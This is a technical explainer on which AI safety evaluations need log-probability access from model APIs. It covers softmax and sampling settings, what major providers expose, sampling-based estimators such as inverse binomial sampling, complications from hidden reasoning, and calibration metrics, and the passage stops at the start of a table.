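# Which AI safety evaluations need access to a model's log-probabilities

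## What log-probabilities are and how an API can expose them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It writes by drawing one of those pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back. The company's computers calculate thousands of probabilities for each word of that answer, but the customer usually receives only the text.

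The text a model generates is enough for ordinary use, but people who test models for safety often want the probabilities too. They may want to know how sure a model is of an answer, how often it would give a dangerous one, whether a certain document was in its training data, or whether the model running today is the one they tested last month. Researchers have published methods that use probabilities to answer each of these questions, and substitutes that use only text. A tester's options depend on what the API returns, and "log-probability access" can mean several quite different things.

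### From logits to the next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use, usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For a given text, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all, which makes every probability positive and the total equal to one. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is zero for a token that is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

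In an example from Anthropic's reference for its Messages API, the user asks for the Greek name for the sun and offers (A) Sol, (B) Helios and (C) Sun. The answer already begins "The best answer is (", so the next token should be a letter. Suppose only three tokens were possible, with invented logits of 4, 2 and 1. T in the last two columns is the temperature, a setting explained below.

| Next token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 2 |
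|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | −0.170 | 0.980 | 0.629 |
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | −2.170 | 0.018 | 0.231 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | −3.170 | 0.002 | 0.140 |

The logits of B and A differ by 2, and so do their log-probabilities. The same is true of any pair of tokens, so log-probabilities keep everything in the logits except a constant added to all of them, which softmax cancels.

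Temperature changes how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. As T approaches zero, the model always picks B. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities as the values at T = 1, whatever temperature the user sets for sampling. An evaluator should check that an API follows the same convention, since values computed at another temperature would describe a different distribution.

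Truncation removes unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the example, setting k = 2 removes C and raises B to 0.881. (Top-k log-probabilities, a kind of output discussed below, do not affect the draw.) Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting p = 0.95 would also remove C, because B and A have a combined probability of 0.958.

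Top-p truncation matters to anyone looking for rare behaviour. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the default top-p is 0.99, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any other value. Under the usual definition of top-p, this setting excludes up to 1% of the probability at each token, and the loss can compound over a long answer. If truncation removed the full 1% at each of 200 tokens, the answers that could still appear would hold only about 13% of the untruncated model's probability (0.99 to the power of 200). The loss is smaller wherever one token has nearly all the probability, but the samples still don't come from quite the same distribution that log-probabilities describe.

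The log-probabilities an API returns for the same prompt can also vary slightly between requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and got values scattered around a stable average. They explain that a server processes many customers' requests in one batch, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may run on different hardware. An evaluator who needs a precise value therefore has to repeat the request and average the results, though this takes far fewer requests than estimating a small probability by counting answers.

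### From one token to a whole text

Each probability depends on the text so far, which makes it easy to combine them. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Let x be the prompt and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the answer. Suppose the model continues with the three tokens "B", ")" and " Helios", which have probabilities 0.844, 0.95 and 0.90. Their log-probabilities are −0.170, −0.051 and −0.105, which add up to −0.326. The probability of the whole sequence is e to that power, or 0.72, so about 72 runs in 100 would begin with these three tokens.

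Even ordinary texts have extremely small probabilities when they are long. If every token in a 200-token passage had a probability of one half, the passage would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, too small for anyone to see it come up by sampling. Its log-probability is −138.6, an ordinary number that a computer can store and compare with another passage's.

### What "log-probability access" can mean

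An API can grant or refuse each of the following separately.

- Text only: the evaluator sees what the model wrote and can count how often something happens.
- Sampling controls and seeds: temperature and truncation settings make the output more or less varied, and a seed, which fixes the random draws, makes a run easier to repeat.
- Prefill: the evaluator writes the start of the answer and sees how the model goes on from there.
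- The log-probability of each generated token: one run gives the probability of the text that the model happened to write.
- Top-k log-probabilities: the evaluator also sees the likeliest alternatives at each position, including those the model passed over.
- Scoring: the evaluator supplies any text, including one the model would almost never write, and gets its log-probability.
- Adjustable token biases: the evaluator adds a number to a chosen token's logit, which can force the token, forbid it or lift it into the top k.
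- The full distribution: every token in the vocabulary gets a value at every position, with no cut-off.

These kinds of access are not cumulative, so an API may offer either prefill or log-probabilities without the other. Discussions of access tiers tend to make fewer distinctions. For example, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists log-probabilities as a single item under "grey-box" access, meaning limited access to a model's internals.

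For evaluators, the most important distinction is between getting log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates and scoring text that the evaluator supplies. An evaluator may want to know how likely a model is to give the wrong answer "A) Sol". In most runs, however, the model writes "B) Helios", and the API returns the log-probabilities of "B", ")" and " Helios". With top-k output, the API also returns the log-probability of "A" in the first position, −2.170, but all later values are for tokens that follow "B". The response doesn't include the log-probability of " Sol" after "A)", and increasing k would not add it.

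An evaluator can still score a document by combining prefill with top-k output. The evaluator prefills "A" and reads the log-probability of ")", then prefills "A)" and reads the log-probability of " Sol". This takes one request per token, so a 200-token document needs 200 requests, and it works only if every token of the document is among the k that the API lists. If a token is not listed, the evaluator knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest value shown. Chauvin and colleagues substitute that lowest value, which is good enough for detecting that a model has changed but would distort the score of an unusual text.

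An evaluator can use a token bias to find the probability of a token below the cut-off, if the API reports its values after applying the bias. Adding 3 to the logit of C raises its probability from 0.042 to 0.468. The evaluator knows the size of the bias and can undo it. A probability of 0.468 means odds of about 0.88 to 1, and dividing by e³ gives 0.044 to 1, or a probability of 0.042. Scoring doesn't require this workaround. In the transformer design that nearly all current models share, the network computes a distribution at every position of its input, so scoring a document takes the provider roughly as much computation as processing a prompt of the same length.

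### What providers expose in December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return few log-probabilities from their newest models, and often none. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the rules for the GPT-6 family, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives them for two of the latest Claude models. Google's *Content generation parameters* still describes log-probability settings, but customers report that newer Gemini models reject them. The row for other hosts, many of which serve open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), is based on a 2025 count by Chauvin and colleagues.

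| Provider and models | Log-probabilities of generated text | Temperature and truncation | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Not accepted | Not in the GPT-6 guide |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off | Only with reasoning switched off | Not in the GPT-6 guide |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | None | Fixed at the defaults | Returns an error |
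| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to customers | Ignored on 3.6 Flash | Unconfirmed |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unsupported on the "latest general-use" models | Unconfirmed |
| Endpoints on OpenRouter, 2025 | 23% of those reachable, with 5 to 20 values per token | Not counted | Not counted |

Where OpenAI and Google offer log-probabilities, they offer them only for text the model generates, not for text the evaluator supplies. According to the reference for OpenAI's Responses API, the option includes log-probabilities "with assistant messages". Google's option returns them for the tokens "chosen by the model".

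Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude, ignores requests for log-probabilities, token biases and seeds, and always returns an empty log-probability field. Evaluators also cannot request several answers to one prompt in a single call. The newest models no longer support prefill, although the Messages API reference documented it. Anthropic also mentions a text watermark, which may be missing when a request uses non-default sampling settings. Watermarks generally work by steering the choice of tokens. Depending on the scheme, this can shift the probabilities or make repeated samples less independent than they look, which could affect frequencies estimated from Claude's output.

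Google has moved in the same direction, though less consistently. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. A customer later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that a request that had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until that day now returned the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the values but the two newer models did not. Another customer noted in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer programming interface had no fields for them. These three are individual customers' reports, and none covers Gemini 4, whose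 Argon version Google made generally available on 13 October 2026.

Sampling controls are disappearing too. Google's guide for app developers, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, has a comment in its sample code that lists temperature, top-k, top-p and the number of candidate answers as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models. The software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post that a request containing these settings can still go through on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the settings have no effect. This is worse for an evaluator than the error Anthropic returns, because someone who asks for temperature zero and gets ordinary random samples may report one of them as the model's most likely answer. Seeds offer limited help because Google promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response.

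### Reasoning models

Many current models generate hidden reasoning, text that comes before the answer and that the API does not show in full. According to a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's models of this kind have lacked log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview. Under the GPT-6 guide, developers must likewise remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra does, but its default is "medium". An evaluator can therefore get log-probabilities from Terra only by selecting "none", and the results may not carry over to the mode that most customers use.

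Documented support has not always worked either. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that requests to GPT-5.2 began to fail even with reasoning off, and someone replied that asking the GPT-5.4 series for top-k values produced an error.

Even if an API returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model's answer, the values would depend on the reasoning that came before it. Suppose half of the model's chains of reasoning settle on B, after which it writes B with probability 0.99, and the other half settle on A, after which it writes B with probability 0.01. The model looks nearly certain in any single run, but its overall probability of answering B is 0.50. An evaluator can find that out only by running the model many times and averaging the probability of B across runs.

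Hidden reasoning also interferes with short, cheap tests. On Claude Fable 5.2 it is always on and counts towards the output limit, so a request for a few tokens can end before any of the answer appears.

### Open-weight models and their hosts

An evaluator with the hardware to run a copy of an open-weight model can read every logit, which gives all the permissions listed above. Chauvin and colleagues did this with five models of up to 8 billion parameters. Evaluators who lack the hardware, or who want to test the service that customers use, depend on the host for access to log-probabilities.

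To see how many hosts return log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers. They sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and got a valid reply from 710. They then repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, which 164 endpoints returned, or 23% of those reachable. Fireworks and Azure returned 5 values per token, xAI returned 8 and the others 20. The 164 endpoints included every available xAI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral.

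That figure is uncertain because 103 endpoints did not reply, many because of rate limits. The share of all endpoints would be 20% if none of those 103 supported log-probabilities and 33% if all of them did. The count also weights little-used and popular endpoints equally, and it reflects what was available through the gateway, which can differ from what a provider offers directly. For example, on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, while its own API still accepted requests for one.

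## Working out what text samples can and cannot recover

An evaluator who receives only text can still estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. For the question about the Greek sun, 1,000 runs would give roughly 844 answers that begin with B, 114 with A and 42 with C. With more runs, these shares approach the true probabilities, provided that the API samples at temperature 1, truncates nothing and draws each answer independently. Under those conditions, an evaluator with unlimited samples could work out the model's whole output distribution, including the log-probability of every text it could write. Evaluators without log-probabilities can therefore recover much of what they lose by paying for more samples.

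People who call a measurement impossible without log-probabilities may mean one of three things. The quantity may be undetermined, because two models could produce exactly the same outputs and still differ in it, so no number of samples would be enough to measure it. The measurement may be impractical, because it needs more samples than the evaluator can pay for or the API allows. Or it may only be noisier, because an affordable number of samples gives a wider margin of error.

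Text samples cannot recover the constant that softmax cancels from the logits, but few evaluations need it. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses log-probabilities in place of logits and gets the same distribution. Truncation is a bigger problem. If an API never samples a certain token, the outputs can look the same whether the model gives that token a probability of 0.005 or one in a billion. Samples from an assistant also don't determine the probabilities of its base model, which is a problem for proposals to use log-perplexity as a policy measure.

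It makes sense to check first whether the outputs determine the quantity, since no number of samples can recover it if they don't. If they do, the remaining work is arithmetic.

### Estimating a probability by counting

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, and an evaluator collects n independent answers. The observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

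relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

To estimate a behaviour's probability p with a relative error of 10%, an evaluator needs n = 100(1 − p)/p samples, which is enough to see a rare behaviour about 100 times.

| True probability | Samples for a 10% relative error | Samples with no occurrence needed to rule out a higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 0.003 | 33,000 | 1,000 |
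| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A million answers of 200 tokens each come to 200 million tokens. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on a commercially available model may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

The last column applies when the behaviour never appears. The chance of seeing nothing in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no occurrence in 1,000 samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.003. This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises against cheating with AI, counts answers and uses this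 bound whenever an API's probabilities don't match the frequencies of the answers it returns.

A bound of 0.003 is weak reassurance for a widely used model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. That figure may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. A request with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples could still have a harmful-answer probability of up to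 0.0003, which would mean 300 harmful answers for every million times users send it.

Log-probabilities remove the need for repeated sampling when the behaviour is one known token. A single request shows that the token C has a probability of 0.042, and one request would also be enough if the probability were 0.000042, provided the API listed the token. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of any harmful answer. Evaluators still have to sample in that case, although importance sampling can reduce the number of samples if they can get log-probabilities for whole answers.

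### Noise in benchmark scores

Many evaluations report an average score over a set of questions, where the stakes of sampling are lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. Let x be the model's expected score on a question, and σ² the variance of its score when it answers that question repeatedly. If the model answers each of N questions once, the variance of its average score is

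Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / N

Var(x) reflects the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier. E[σ²], the average of σ² over questions, reflects randomness in the model's answers. Adding questions reduces both parts, but asking each question K times divides only E[σ²] by K.

If the answer is a single token, using token probabilities removes E[σ²]. The evaluator records the probability of the correct token, which is the expected score, instead of scoring the answer as 1 or 0. Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is spread evenly, so that x is uniform between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so using token probabilities cuts the total variance by two thirds. Resampling approaches the same two-thirds reduction as the number of answers per question grows. The variance falls by a third with two answers per question, by half with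 four and by five ninths with six.

For a test of 500 such questions, sampling one answer per question gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Sampling six per question, or 3,000 in all, reduces it to 1.5 points, while using token probabilities reduces it to 1.3 points with 500 requests. The measurement is therefore noisier without log-probabilities, but the evaluator can recover most of the lost precision by sampling more answers.

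Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise. In a true-or-false test with the same uniform spread of difficulty, a model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so every expected score becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run variance, but Var(x), the variance of the expected scores across questions, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can also change. If the expected scores are spread uniformly from 1/3 to 1 instead, their mean is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature zero.

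Miller did not measure the size of the two parts, but Wang (2025) did in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, comparing each of many pairs of models on the same questions. The randomness of the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when there is one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

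In tests like these, the model writes out a solution or a program, so no single token's probability could have replaced the averaging. Charnock and colleagues cite Miller when they argue that log-probabilities let evaluators estimate performance directly instead of sampling, but Miller makes this claim only for evaluations in which the model answers without reasoning first.

Sometimes an evaluator cares only about one fixed set of questions, such as when checking whether a model has changed since last month. Var(x) then drops out because the questions are the same both times, and the only sampling error left comes from the randomness of the answers. Log-probabilities help most in this case because they remove all of that error.

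### Estimating the log-probability of a supplied text

An evaluator can't practically estimate the probability of a long text by counting how often it appears among sampled answers, because it will almost never appear. If the API accepts prefill but returns no log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead prefill the text up to each token and count how often the model samples that token next.

The obvious method is to draw a fixed number of samples at each position and take the logarithm of the share that match the token being scored. If the token never appears, that share is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the estimated probability. It also scores words rather than tokens, since the evaluator may not know how the model splits text into tokens, and gives partial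 credit when the model produces a word of similar meaning. If a word gets no credit, its estimate is the logarithm of the constant the researchers chose.

No other correction removes the bias. With a fixed number of samples M, any estimate depends only on how many of them matched, so its expected value is a polynomial in the token's true probability p. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches zero and log p does not, so the two can't be equal for every p. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 and the evaluator draws 100 samples, then adds one to both the number of matches and the number of samples. About 90% of the time, no sample matches and the estimate is log(1/101), or −4.6, while the true value is −6.9. Errors of this kind all make the token seem more likely than it is, so they add up over a long text instead of cancelling.

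Inverse binomial sampling solves the problem by letting the number of samples vary. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, developed it, from statistical results of the 1940s and 1950s, for models of human and animal behaviour that researchers can run but whose probabilities they can't calculate. An API with prefill presents the same situation. At each position, the evaluator samples until the supplied token appears. If this happens on try K, the evaluator adds

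S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

to a running total, or nothing if K = 1. At the end of the text, the total with a minus sign in front is the estimated log-probability. In the sun example, if A first appears on the fourth try, S is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83. The true value is 2.17.

A single estimate can be well off, but the average over many repetitions is exactly right. Let p be the token's probability and q = 1 − p. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k tries all fail, which happens with probability qᵏ. The expected sum is therefore

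E[S] = q + q²/2 + q³/3 + … = −log(1 − q) = −log p

where the second step is the standard series for the logarithm. The cost follows from the same reasoning. The evaluator makes another try after k failures with probability qᵏ, so the expected number of tries is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q), or 1/p.

For the variance, square the sum. The product of 1/j and 1/k appears only if the first max(j, k) tries fail. Separating the terms with j = k from the rest gives

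E[S²] = Σₖ qᵏ/k² + 2 Σₖ Hₖ₋₁ qᵏ/k

where Hₖ₋₁ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). Next, square the series for E[S] and group the terms whose exponents add up to k. Since 1/(j(k − j)) equals (1/j + 1/(k − j))/k, the result is

(E[S])² = 2 Σₖ Hₖ₋₁ qᵏ/k

Subtracting one from the other leaves

Var(S) = Σₖ qᵏ/k² ≤ Σₖ 1/k² = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The variance per token therefore stays below 1.64 however unlikely the token is. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that the standard deviation is within 30% of the theoretical minimum. They also concede that a fixed number of samples M gives slightly better precision for the same amount of sampling once M is far above 1/p, but an evaluator who doesn't know p can't tell whether M is large enough.

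For the earlier 200-token passage, in which every token has a probability of one half, one pass takes 400 requests on average and estimates the log-probability of −138.6 with a standard deviation of 10.8. Averaging 100 passes reduces the standard deviation to 1.1 but takes 40,000 requests. An API that offered scoring would return the exact figure in one request. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes losing this efficiency as the drawback of approximating probabilities by repeated sampling.

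Token probabilities vary more in real text, and rare tokens account for most of the requests. If 20 of the 200 tokens had a probability of 0.001, one pass would take 20,360 requests on average instead of 400. The number of requests has no upper limit, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to give up on a token. If the evaluator stops after 1,000 failures, no token can add more than 7.49 to the total, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006. Rarer tokens then look more likely than they are. API rules can also add to the cost. OpenAI required at least 16 output tokens per request for some models reached through OpenRouter, which would make the evaluator pay for 15 tokens that the method discards.

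Ranking texts roughly by log-probability takes far fewer samples than estimating each log-probability accurately. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which requires only information about which texts are more likely under the model. The researchers prompted OLMo-7B, an open-weight model, with 16-token openings from its training data and checked how often it produced the true next token. One sample per opening gave a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true log-probabilities, rising to 0.85 with 4 samples and 0.92 with 16. The test worked at all three settings, but it used three million openings, so taking 16 samples for each required 48 million samples in total.

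Researchers also change what they measure to suit the access they have. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) scores the actions an AI agent might take, which requires the log-probability of supplied text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned log-probabilities only for text they generated, so the researchers asked these models whether the context supported a proposed action and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". They describe this as a weaker test. A model's judgement of an action is a different quantity from its probability of taking that action, so more samples would not make the two tests equivalent.

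### What breaks the estimate

The proof assumes that samples are drawn independently from the untruncated distribution at temperature 1, and that the context is the evaluator's own text. Commercial APIs can violate each of these assumptions.

Truncation is the most common obstacle. If it excludes a token in the supplied text, sampling will never produce that token, and the remaining tokens will come up slightly too often. With top-p at 0.99, the setting Anthropic fixes for its newer models, the excess is at most 0.01 in log-probability per token, or 2 over 200 tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports much tighter settings for Qwen3 when the model reasons, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens. Even without truncation, a low temperature makes rare tokens harder to find. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of C in the sun example falls from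 0.042 to 0.0024, so it takes about 17 times as many draws to appear.

Without prefill, the evaluator can estimate the probability of an answer's first token but can't control the context for the second. Pasting the passage into the user's message and asking the model to continue it doesn't help, because the model is then responding to an instruction, and the samples measure probabilities for a different prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reject prefill, so the token-by-token method can't be used on either.

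When an output filter blocks certain answers, the rate an evaluator observes depends on both the model and the filter. An evaluator of a finished product may want that combined rate, but Charnock and colleagues note that such safeguards can hide the model's own capabilities. Discarding the blocked answers and sampling again introduces another error. If the filter blocks a fifth of all answers but never the one under study, that answer will seem 25% more common than it is.

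Caching can make samples dependent on each other. Some services store a reply and send it again when they receive the same request, and 1,000 copies of that reply contain no more information than one. Inverse binomial sampling would never finish if the stored reply were a miss. A fixed seed can also make every reply the same. Prompt caching doesn't affect independence, because the provider reuses only its calculations for the prompt and draws a new answer each time.

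### Why hidden reasoning requires sampling

For a reasoning model, as the earlier example showed, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is an average over every chain of reasoning z that the model might have drawn:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z)

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) both give this formula and distinguish its result from the probability the model assigns to an answer when it responds without reasoning. The log-probabilities that GPT-6.1 Terra offers are for answers given without reasoning.

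The log-probability of an answer token after one chain of reasoning is a third quantity, P(y | x, z). *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question before the model reasons from uncertainty after a particular chain. Even with full access to the weights, the average over chains is hard to calculate, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes fully specifying the distribution as intractable, and approximates it by running the model repeatedly. In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite a job candidate to interview. On eight prompts that the researchers had picked because the answers varied, the model answered yes in 46% of runs on average, a rate that a single yes-or-no answer could not have shown.

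After a chain of reasoning, a model can give its answer token a probability close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested open-weight models that read both images and text. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and its confidence rose as its reasoning moved toward the wrong figure. Across their tests, reasoning usually made the models more accurate but made answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters and the tasks involved images, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest text models. They favour the explanation that the reasoning has already settled the answer before the model writes it, and this explanation doesn't depend on images.

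Log-probabilities can still reduce the noise, by an amount that depends on where the randomness comes from. Miller's decomposition applies here, with chains of reasoning in place of questions. In the earlier example, half the chains lead to B with probability 0.99 and half with probability 0.01. Counting answers gives a variance of 0.25 per run. Averaging the probability of B instead gives 0.2401, because nearly all the variation is between chains. After 100 runs, this lowers the standard error from 0.050 to 0.049, a negligible improvement.

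When a behaviour is rare, log-probabilities can save many runs or none. If every chain of thought ends with a 0.001 chance of a particular answer token, one log-probability gives the rate, while counting answers takes about 100,000 runs to reach a 10% relative error. If instead one chain in 1,000 makes that answer certain and the others rule it out, the evaluator has to keep sampling until such a chain appears, with or without log-probabilities.

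An evaluator with text-only access can still estimate an answer's probability by counting final answers, because each run draws a new chain of reasoning and the observed rate averages over those chains. However, the reasoning makes every sample longer. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the 33,000 samples needed to estimate a probability of 0.003 would use 66 million tokens, plus the answers themselves.

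The probability of a long supplied text is harder to estimate, even if the API accepts prefill after the reasoning. After prefilling "B", the evaluator needs the next token's probability averaged over the reasoning chains that would have led to "B", but each new request draws from all chains, including those that would have led to "A". Van Opheusden and colleagues exclude such models from their method when a hidden process makes it impractical to sample the next response given the earlier ones. The evaluator can treat a short answer as a single unit and sample complete runs until it appears, which takes 1/p runs on average for an answer with probability p. A 200-token document would take too many runs for this to be practical.

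## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. This matters for safety because people and programs may use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. To measure calibration, an evaluator asks the model questions with known answers, then records its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. The evaluator then groups the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right.

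As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, the usual metrics need only a confidence and a judgement of correctness for each answer. The confidence can come from log-probabilities or from sources that need only text, which often work better on reasoning models.

### Three ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with more weight on bins that hold more answers:

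ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. The Brier score and the log score skip the bins and score each answer separately. Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log score = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower scores are better on all three measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five with a confidence of 0.6, of which two are right.

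| Confidence | Right | Gap | Sum of Brier terms | Sum of log terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 | 4 × 0.105 + 1 × 2.303 = 2.72 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 | 2 × 0.511 + 3 × 0.916 = 3.77 |
| Average over all ten | 6 of 10 | ECE 0.15 | Brier score 0.225 | Log score 0.649 |

A model that gets the same six answers right but reports 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero, the best possible score, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the four errors. Its other two scores are worse than those of the model in the table, at 0.240 and 0.673. Because ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, many researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.71 for the model in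 the table and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the one that always reports 0.6. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would get a perfect 1.

The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. They also reward accuracy. A perfectly calibrated confidence of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A Brier score well above 0.25 is therefore a clear sign of miscalibration, but a lower score could reflect calibration, accuracy or both.

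The log score can become infinite with surrogates that can assign a probability of zero. Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.9, all ten samples will match it about 35% of the time. The confidence is then 1, so the answer is assigned zero probability of being wrong. If it is wrong, the Brier penalty is 1, but the log penalty is infinite, and one such case makes the average infinite.

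If ten samples all give the same wrong answer, the estimated confidence is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Adding one to the number of matches and two to the number of samples lowers the confidence to 11/12 and the loss to 2.48. With 100 unanimous samples, the same correction gives a loss of 4.62, so the result depends partly on how many samples the evaluator drew. The Brier score is less sensitive to the number of samples. For a fixed answer that the model gives with probability p, the noise from n samples adds p(1 − p)/n to the score on average, which is at most 0.025 for ten samples.

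### Four sources of confidence

| Source | Access needed | Calls per question | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
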